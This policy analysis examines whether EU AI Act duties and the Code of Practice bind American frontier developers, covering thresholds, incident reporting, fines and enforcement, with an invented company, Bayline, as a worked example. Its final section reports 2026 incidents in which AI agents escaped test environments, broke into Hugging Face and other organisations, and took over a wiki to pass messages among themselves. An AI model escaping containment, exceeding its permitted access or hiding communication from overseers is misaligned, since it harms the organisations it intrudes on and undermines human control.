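Trahan is also short of votes. A floor bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump's signature, since Democrats are at least 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. As of August, the FRONTIER Act had been sent to two committees, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, observed in June that preempting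 state AI laws would take bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved, and the elections have made that compromise more necessary.

State rules are likely to grow. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill died in the state senate, will sit in that chamber.

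After the elections, lawsuits are the only remaining route to premise 2, and the government's case against the frontier laws looks weak. If the government defeated one of the three laws, the other two would stay in force until it challenged them too, though the laws are similar enough that a ruling against one would threaten the others.

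## What EU law requires of American frontier developers

If Congress or a court removed the state frontier laws and nothing replaced them, American frontier developers would still owe safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Premise 3 is that those duties bind the companies and have real effect. The Act's text is enough to decide whether they bind. The EU last amended that text in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a line-by-line comparison by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the changes postponed some of the Act's other duties but left the main articles on general-purpose models (51, 53, 55 and 101) as they were.

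### Why the Act covers a company in San Francisco

Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name.

Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first commercial supply of a model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU. A company that offers a free chatbot to people in Lyon has therefore placed the model behind it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts downloads, cloud services and access through a programming interface. Even a model used only inside a company can count if the company needs it to provide a product or service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

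When a European company adapts an American model, the American developer normally remains the model's provider. The Commission treats the European company as a new provider only in exceptional cases, generally when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model in California, used it only for research and never offered it in the EU would have no obligations under these articles. But a company that plans a European release may have to notify the Commission before training starts, and it must also assess risks that arise from developing the model, though no article reconciles these duties with the exclusion.

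Under Article 54, an American developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before it releases a model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and deals with the AI Office on the developer's behalf. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This arrangement gives the AI Office a contact within EU jurisdiction even when the developer has no European office.

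### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The duties that most resemble the state frontier laws apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* uses 10^23 training operations as a guide to which models are general-purpose. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many.

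A developer may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold, and it was reviewing the 10^25 figure in spring 2026.

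The review matters less for the companies in this dispute than for smaller ones. The state laws' threshold is ten times the EU's, so any developer subject to SB 53 would almost certainly face the heavier EU duties too if it offered the same model in Europe.

### The duties in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

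- keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it, and supply it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have reserved their rights;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

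A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources;
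- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible corrective measures;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The words "at Union level" mean that an American company must make this assessment to protect people in Europe, and no article requires it to consider dangers specific to the United States. In practice, the difference is small for the worst dangers. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, tests done to comply with EU law would reveal the problem wherever the victims were likely to live.

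Article 55's loose wording is a bigger limitation. It sets no deadline in days for reporting an incident, lists no particular dangers and leaves "adequate" protection undefined, so two companies could read the same four duties and do very different amounts of work. The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail.

### From the Act's duties to the Code's procedure

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

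The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the safety chapter with American state bills and voluntary industry commitments. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all include a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and some publication of the framework. The EU's version covers more models and a wider range of harms than any of the state laws.

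A company that follows the safety chapter begins with its framework, which explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk. The framework divides each risk into tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover a model that repeats textbook knowledge, and a high tier one that could guide a novice through making a weapon. The company decides in advance which tiers it will accept and which safeguards each one needs. It must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so that it has a plan for a more capable successor.

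During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, such as each time the computing power used reaches a certain level. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks the model could pose, tests the model for them and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the results with its risk tiers. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and the Code commits it not to go ahead until it judges the risk acceptable.

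The company sends the AI Office a model report that describes the model, gives the test results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. After release, the company monitors how people use the model, updates the report as circumstances change and reports serious incidents.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No such document by name | A framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, with full access for the AI Office |
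| Dangers to assess | Systemic risks at Union level | Four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Decision to release | No approval from the Commission | Release only if the company judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria |
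| Report on a new model | Technical documentation, on request | A model report by the date of release |
| First report of an incident | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Publication | Summary of training content | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |

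Only the requirements in the middle column are law. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for missing the Code's five-day deadline. It would have to find that the company had also broken the Act, for instance by reporting with undue delay.

Signing the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Act gives a legal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow European harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until the EU publishes such a standard for these duties, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

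The Commission still treats signatories differently. It concentrates on checking whether they keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Officials can therefore use the five-day deadline to judge what counts as "undue delay", and a signatory that missed it by a month would have trouble arguing that its report was prompt.

### Who signed

As of September 2026, the Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list is shorter than in August 2025, when Euronews (2025) counted some 26 signatories, but none of the large American companies that Euronews named then has left it.

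xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, while it can rely on the Code for the duties closest to those in the state frontier laws.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, the company complained that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe has taken "the wrong path on AI". A developer that hasn't signed must still report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, so a company that rejected the Code may still end up using it as a benchmark.

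Companies outside the Code can also expect more requests for information and demands for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. Meta can still choose its own methods, but it must justify each one.

### One model from training to release

An invented case shows the combined effect. Bayline, a San Francisco software company with an annual turnover of €2 billion, has signed the whole Code and wants to train its first frontier model and sell access to it in Europe.

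On 4 January 2027 Bayline's board approves a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU threshold. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, so Bayline must notify by 18 January. Training starts on 1 February and runs at a steady rate for a hundred days, so the model crosses 10^25 operations after two days. If Bayline counted its two weeks from then, its notice would be late.

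Bayline notifies the Commission on the last permitted day. Under the Code, it has until 15 February to settle its safety framework, and five working days after that to give the AI Office full access to it. Meanwhile, training continues and Bayline's engineers run the quick tests the framework calls for.

When training ends in May, Bayline begins the full assessment. Suppose its testers get the model to give useful help with one step in making a nerve agent, which puts the model in a tier that Bayline's framework accepts only with safeguards. Bayline adds filters that block such requests and trains the model further to refuse them. Outside evaluators then spend several weeks trying to get around the safeguards and fail. Bayline's managers judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act required Bayline to evaluate the model and reduce the risk. The tiers, the rule for accepting the risk and the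 outside evaluators came from the Code.

Bayline plans to release the model in the EU on 1 July. The Act requires it to have a European representative by then, along with its technical documentation, the information for companies that will build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Under the Code, it must also send the AI Office a model report by 1 July. It may take up to 15 working days longer, until 22 July, if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report on time.

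The EU has no licensing system for general-purpose models, so Bayline does not need the AI Office's approval and may release its model on 1 July even if nobody there has read the report. The Act also does not stop Bayline from releasing the model in the United States on 1 June, in which case Americans would be using it for a month before the AI Office received the report.

On 6 September Bayline discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. Under the Code, its initial report is due within five days, by 11 September. If Bayline had not signed the Code, it would have to report "without undue delay", and its lawyers might argue with the Commission over whether three weeks was too long.

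### What the AI Office can do about a breach

The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since 2 August 2026. Article 88 makes it the sole enforcer of the duties on general-purpose models, a role it carries out through the AI Office. A national regulator in France or Italy can ask the Commission to act but cannot itself pursue Bayline for breaking Article 55.

The AI Office could learn of a problem from an incident report, an alert by the scientific panel or a business customer. Article 89 gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model the right to complain about its provider. Before using its formal powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

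The AI Office's first formal step is usually a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company has to supply and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding. The AI Office sent the first ones within a month of gaining the power.

If Bayline's answers left doubts about its compliance, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It could also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even without suspecting the company of breaking any rule. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

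Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, adopt safeguards against a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request safeguards only if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although withdrawal is the harshest measure. A company that contested a withdrawal would probably argue that the general requirement for measures to be "necessary and appropriate" demands comparable evidence. During a structured dialogue, a developer can also avoid an order by offering commitments that the Commission may then make binding.

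The Commission can enforce each of these steps with fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds: breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and before deciding it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

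The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million could be fined more than 3% of its turnover. Bayline's maximum is €60 million, though the Commission could reduce the fine in view of Bayline's commitments under the Code.

These powers do not cover sales of Bayline's model outside the EU. The Commission could ask Bayline to withdraw the model from the European market, but customers in Ohio would keep their access unless Bayline chose to withdraw it there too. American sales affect only the Commission's calculation of the fine, because the 3% applies to worldwide turnover.

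## Whether the EU duties are weak, delayed or avoidable

Premise 3 is that EU duties bind American developers and have real effect. Sceptics accept that the AI Act formally covers companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but argue that it changes little about what they do because its duties are weak, delayed and avoidable. If they are right, blocking the state laws would leave frontier developers with no effective regulator anywhere, and Americans would have more to fear from that than from EU regulation.

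### Companies set their own limits

Under the Code of Practice, each company decides which risks it will accept. Suppose Bayline, the invented San Francisco developer, wrote a framework that allowed it to release a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Bayline could then release that model without breaking its own rules.

SB 53, which also lets companies set their own limits, would do little about this. The AI Act goes further because Article 55 requires Bayline to mitigate systemic risk, and following a framework is only one way to show that it has done so. The Commission could therefore fine Bayline for leaving a grave risk in place even if the company had kept every promise in its framework. But nobody knows how much mitigation the Commission would demand, because it has not yet decided a case under Article 55. The article's loose wording would also make a fine harder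 to defend in court.

Developers also do not need permission to release a model, whereas a drug company must obtain authorisation before it sells a new medicine in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the developer does not have to wait for the result. If the Commission later restricted the model, a company that runs it on its own servers could cut off European customers within hours, but a company that had published the weights could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The lack of prior approval is therefore a more serious weakness in the rules for open models than for the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell.

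The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026 three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter that the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed. They warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These groups want stricter enforcement and have reason to stress the gaps, but the Act's design supports their warning. Bayline counts the operations in its own training run and writes the report on its own tests. The Code's outside evaluators provide some check, though Bayline picks them.

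The AI Office is adding staff, but it started with few for the size of its task. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office would hire 38 more people to monitor AI companies, and that the Commission had launched a tool for whistleblowers. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act promise the office "adequate resources" without naming a sum.

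Much of what the office learns stays secret because Articles 53 and 55 place companies' documents, including trade secrets, under a duty of confidentiality (Osborne Clarke's text of the Act). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a 2025 essay by the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, criticises OpenAI for asking California to accept the Code in place of state law. It argues that under the Code, companies mostly give information to regulators and customers on request and public disclosure is optional, whereas SB 53 makes companies publish their safety protocols.

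The Code's transparency chapter requires companies to give the AI Office documents only on request, but its safety chapter requires them to send their framework and model reports unasked. European officials may therefore see more than the Californian public does. The duties still bind companies when the documents are confidential, but they are less useful to outsiders, such as American researchers and journalists, who could not check whether a company had kept its word. The Act requires only a few things to be made public, including a summary of each model's training content and the Commission's list of models that carry systemic risk.

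Another complaint is that companies can choose whether to sign the Code. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that such codes have "limited legal effect". The same regulation removed the Commission's power to strengthen a code by formally approving it and giving it "general validity within the Union".

But a company that has signed nothing must still meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55 and answer the AI Office's formal questions. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the office. Ignoring such a request is a separate ground for a fine, even if the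 company's model is safe.

### A late start

The model duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, so they barely bound anyone in their first year. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The requests to more than 30 companies suggest that this leniency weakened compliance. A year after the law began requiring companies to publish a training summary, dozens apparently had not done so, though some may have had a lawful reason because the Act gives older models more time.

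Article 111 gives companies until 2 August 2027 to bring a general-purpose model into compliance if they placed it on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Models released in Europe on or after that date have no grace period. The exception matters less as companies replace their models, and by December 2026 it covers no model that a frontier developer has introduced in the past sixteen months.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company's further work on a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. A company that trained a large model in early 2025 and has improved it ever since could therefore argue that the newest version still falls under the grace period. The argument would work only until August 2027 and would fail for any model that started from a new large training run.

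If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027 and kept its year-long gap between state and federal framework rules, the EU grace period would leave models released in Europe before August 2025 with no binding framework requirement in either the EU or the US until August 2027. Newer, more capable models, which worry legislators most, would already be subject to EU duties.

#### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

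The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, postponed some of the Act's rules, which has led many people to believe that the EU delayed the whole Act. The EU adopted the regulation on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

Those rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which are products put to sensitive uses. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives examples from two groups, with recruitment, credit decisions, education and law enforcement in the first and medical devices, toys and lifts in the second. According to the recitals, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the rules.

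| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems by use, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

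The confusion is understandable because the Commission's power over models and the first high-risk rules were both due on 2 August 2026. Only the high-risk date moved, and the law firm Cooley notes that the model requirements and the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original schedule. In the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the Omnibus changed only the paragraph on assessing codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to formally approve them.

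The postponed rules are much more like Colorado's law on automated decisions than like SB 53. Europe has put off rules that would address biased hiring software, but the delay does not support the claim that it has put off regulating frontier models.

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office in one respect. New Articles 75a to 75d let its officials inspect a company's premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, says that these powers cover providers of general-purpose models, but the regulation grants them only over certain AI systems, including products that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office could therefore use them against OpenAI if ChatGPT broke the Act's rules on labelling AI content. If the only failing were poor testing of the model behind ChatGPT, the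 Office would have to rely on its older powers over models, which include no daily penalty.

### Ways around the rules

Refusing to sign the Code, as Meta did, is the simplest way to avoid the EU duties, but it achieves the least. Keeping a model out of Europe, or releasing it there late, is more effective because the model duties largely depend on a European release.

Companies have delayed launching AI products in the EU before. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories on 10 May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July and said it had first consulted regulators and other experts.

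Apple announced on 21 June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from European users because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It said the law's requirement of compatibility with other companies' products could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones about nine months later, at the end of March 2025.

Meta went furthest, telling the news site Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it published the models that September, their licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products built on them. Meta objected mainly to data protection law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts for training.

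None of the three companies cited the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which did not yet apply, as a reason. The cases show that large American companies will keep products out of Europe for legal reasons and that most of them come back within a year, but not how a frontier developer would respond to the AI Act.

The closest recent case concerns Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to learn about the model and planned to ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU. This is not a clear case of a company escaping the Act, since Anthropic sells other models in Europe and has signed the whole Code. But the Commission is in an awkward position, because it enforces the rules on American models while asking an American company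 for access to one. Developers know that a regulator that wants a product has less reason to threaten its maker with removal from the market.

EU duties would also not cover a model that stayed entirely in the United States. If Congress had removed the state rules, no safety law written for frontier developers would apply to it.

#### Research and testing

The Act's exemptions for pure research models and for pre-market work do not help a company for long if it intends to sell its model. Once a model is on sale in Europe, it no longer serves research alone. The pre-market exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so it would not apply to a public trial in Lyon.

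The exemptions matter most while a company is testing a new model on its own computers. A model can do harm in that period, for instance by escaping a test and breaking into another company's network. The Act does not reconcile the exemption with the duty to assess development risks. In October 2026, lawyers were disputing how far the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and the Commission has not settled the question.

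### Pressure from Washington

A company might also avoid the model duties through politics. The Commission alone enforces them, and it also negotiates trade with the United States for all the member states. Officials who want to avoid a tariff could therefore slow a case against an American developer, and no national regulator could take the case over.

On 25 August 2025 President Trump warned that countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory would face extra tariffs and limits on their access to American chips. On 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Trump responded the same day by threatening a trade investigation.

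The Commission kept opening cases after that. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hit by EU Abuse of Dominance Probe Over AI Tools* (2025) describes an investigation, announced on 9 December, into whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers and favoured its own AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hit by EU Warning to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that two months later the Commission warned Meta it would intervene unless WhatsApp opened up to rival AI assistants. The Commission acted in both cases despite the friction with the Trump administration that both reports anticipated.

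This record supports premise 3, but only indirectly. Both cases rest on competition law, which the Commission has enforced for decades and the EU's courts have ruled on many times. A first case under Article 55 would carry more legal risk, and officials would find it easier to justify caution. The effects of political pressure are also hard to see from outside, because the Commission could accept modest commitments from a company, interpret a duty narrowly or delay a case, and give a defensible legal reason each time.

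The first test of the EU duties will be whether the Commission opens formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to do so that month or in January, and that this could raise tensions with Washington. A postponement to January would prove little, but the sceptics' case would become much stronger if the Commission dropped the plan without explanation.

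### What a fine costs compared with leaving

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion a year, a fifth of which, $8 billion, comes from the EU. Its maximum fine, at 3% of worldwide turnover, is $1.2 billion. Leaving Europe to avoid that fine would cost the company $8 billion in sales every year, more than six times as much.

European sales overstate what a company would lose by leaving, because it would also stop paying to serve its customers there. At a 15% profit margin on those sales, it would lose $1.2 billion a year, the same as the maximum fine. At a lower margin, one maximum fine would exceed a year's European profit. But the company would pay a fine once and lose the profit every year, so leaving would make financial sense only if it expected repeated heavy fines or made very little money in Europe.

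The example doesn't show that the company would obey the rules, because it could stay in Europe and ignore them. A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of complying with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a 10% chance each year of a maximum fine, the expected cost would be $120 million a year, so the company would comply if compliance cost $50 million but not if it cost $200 million. With a 1% chance, the expected cost would fall to $12 million, and ignoring the rules would be cheaper in both cases.

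The chance of a fine therefore matters most, but nobody can estimate it yet because the Commission has not fined anyone under these provisions. The size of any fine is also uncertain. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines would probably fall well below the maximum.

Other omissions make the Act look weaker than it is. The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, which could cost the company much of its $8 billion even if it did not choose to leave. The company might also lose customers outside Europe, since multinationals may prefer a supplier they can use in every office.

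Delaying a release in Europe costs a company much less than leaving the market. Suppose the developer's new model would raise its European sales by 10%, or $800 million a year. Releasing it there three months late, while older models stayed on sale, would cost the company about $200 million in sales. It might accept that loss to gain time for its paperwork or to see how the Commission treated a competitor. This fits the earlier cases, in which Google, Apple and Meta held back particular products but kept doing business in Europe. With a delay, Europeans get the model a few months late, and the company still has to comply when it releases it.

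### What holds in December 2026

The EU duties are weak in that they let companies choose their own risk limits, supply most of the evidence about themselves and release models without approval. They are still mandatory, because the Commission can demand documents, test models and fine companies even if they have never signed the Code.

Delay was a good reason to doubt premise 3 until August 2026. The delay now applies only to models released before August 2025, and it will end in August 2027. The Omnibus adds no further delay.

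A company can still avoid the duties for models it never offers in Europe and, depending on how the Commission and the courts read Article 2, for models still in testing. A developer with a large European business can realistically comply, delay release or risk enforcement. It is unknown how likely the Commission is to act. As of early December it had sent questions and was assessing the replies, but it had not opened formal proceedings, ordered any company to change a model or imposed a fine. The EU duties legally bind American developers, but whether those duties have much effect now depends on enforcement.

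## The first EU enforcement test, after the 2026 agent incidents

When the Commission gained its power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, it already had incidents to look into. In July, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission's response is the best evidence so far on whether EU duties have real effect, as premise 3 claims.

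The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Before August, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to use the powers with resolve. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The six-month mark is 2 February 2027.

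### The August requests

The AI Office's first requests for information came in two sets, one on safety and the other on training data and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman told Borak that they were in the US, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

Sources give different dates for these requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the AI Office sent them on 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The 29 August date is too late, because Borak's report of 26 August describes requests that companies had already received. The Commission spoke about the requests again on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), which may be why some accounts place them at the end of August.

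The other conflict is over whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules on AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision.

But as Mondaq explains, that distinction applies to Article 75, which concerns AI systems. Requests to model developers come under Article 91, which has no voluntary version, and a developer that ignores one can face a fine under Article 101. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had said before August that requests for information would "become mandatory" once the powers applied, according to Agence Europe. The August requests were therefore formal demands despite their title. A company that ignored one might argue that the title had misled it, but that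 argument would be more likely to reduce a fine than to prevent one.

### What the companies reported

There were more incidents than the two that became public in July. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had two earlier incidents, which show how the EU's duty to report works in practice.

In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report this (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In the other case, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, making about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 5 September, and two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report.

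Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when OpenAI had filed the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the filing date matters most, because the Act requires a report "without undue delay" and the takeover happened in the spring. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage, so OpenAI could argue that none of the Code of Practice's deadlines for serious incidents applied. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so the AI Office could not have relied on OpenAI's monitoring to learn of it.

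On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the July incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. American authorities had less claim to such reports. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

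### The October inquiry

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, in line with the Commission's announced plan to try dialogue before compulsion.

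Bloomberg later reported that the Commission had asked for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. KultureGeek is a small French technology site, and no other outlet appears to have confirmed those details. If the details are correct, each company most likely received the general safety questions in August and a request about the incidents in October.

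Virkkunen discussed the requests in two speeches. On 9 October she told the AI Office's scientific advisory panel that the first safety requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin on 14 October she said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules.

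Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, writes that she confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in Dublin, but Constantin, who quotes the speech, says she did not name the companies. A news agency report published by the Swiss site cash.ch had already linked both companies to the requests on 9 October.

The panel, whose members include the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, has so far had an advisory role. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent its requests on the panel's advice, but the August requests went out more than six weeks before the panel's 9 October meeting, so that meeting cannot have prompted them. The panel could become more directly involved if the Commission decides to test a model itself, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call.

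According to the cash.ch report, Virkkunen also said that companies' warnings about their own systems might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She feared that competition would lead some companies to release products they had not tested enough. But the harm in July came from the tests, before the companies had released some of the models involved, and the Act's requirements at that stage are much less clear.

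### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Suppose Bayline, the invented San Francisco developer, is still testing its new model in June 2027 and plans to release it in Europe on 1 July. An agent running on the model escapes the test environment and breaks into a company's network in Lyon. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to anything Bayline did in June, because Article 2 excludes pre-market testing.

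Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, lent this view some support when he told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Four members of the European Parliament go further, saying that current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and knows the text well, but he and his colleagues also want new liability rules, so they have reason to stress the gaps in existing ones.

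The Commission has given two answers that do not quite match. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would cover Bayline from the day training began in February. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Regnier took a similar position in October, saying the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

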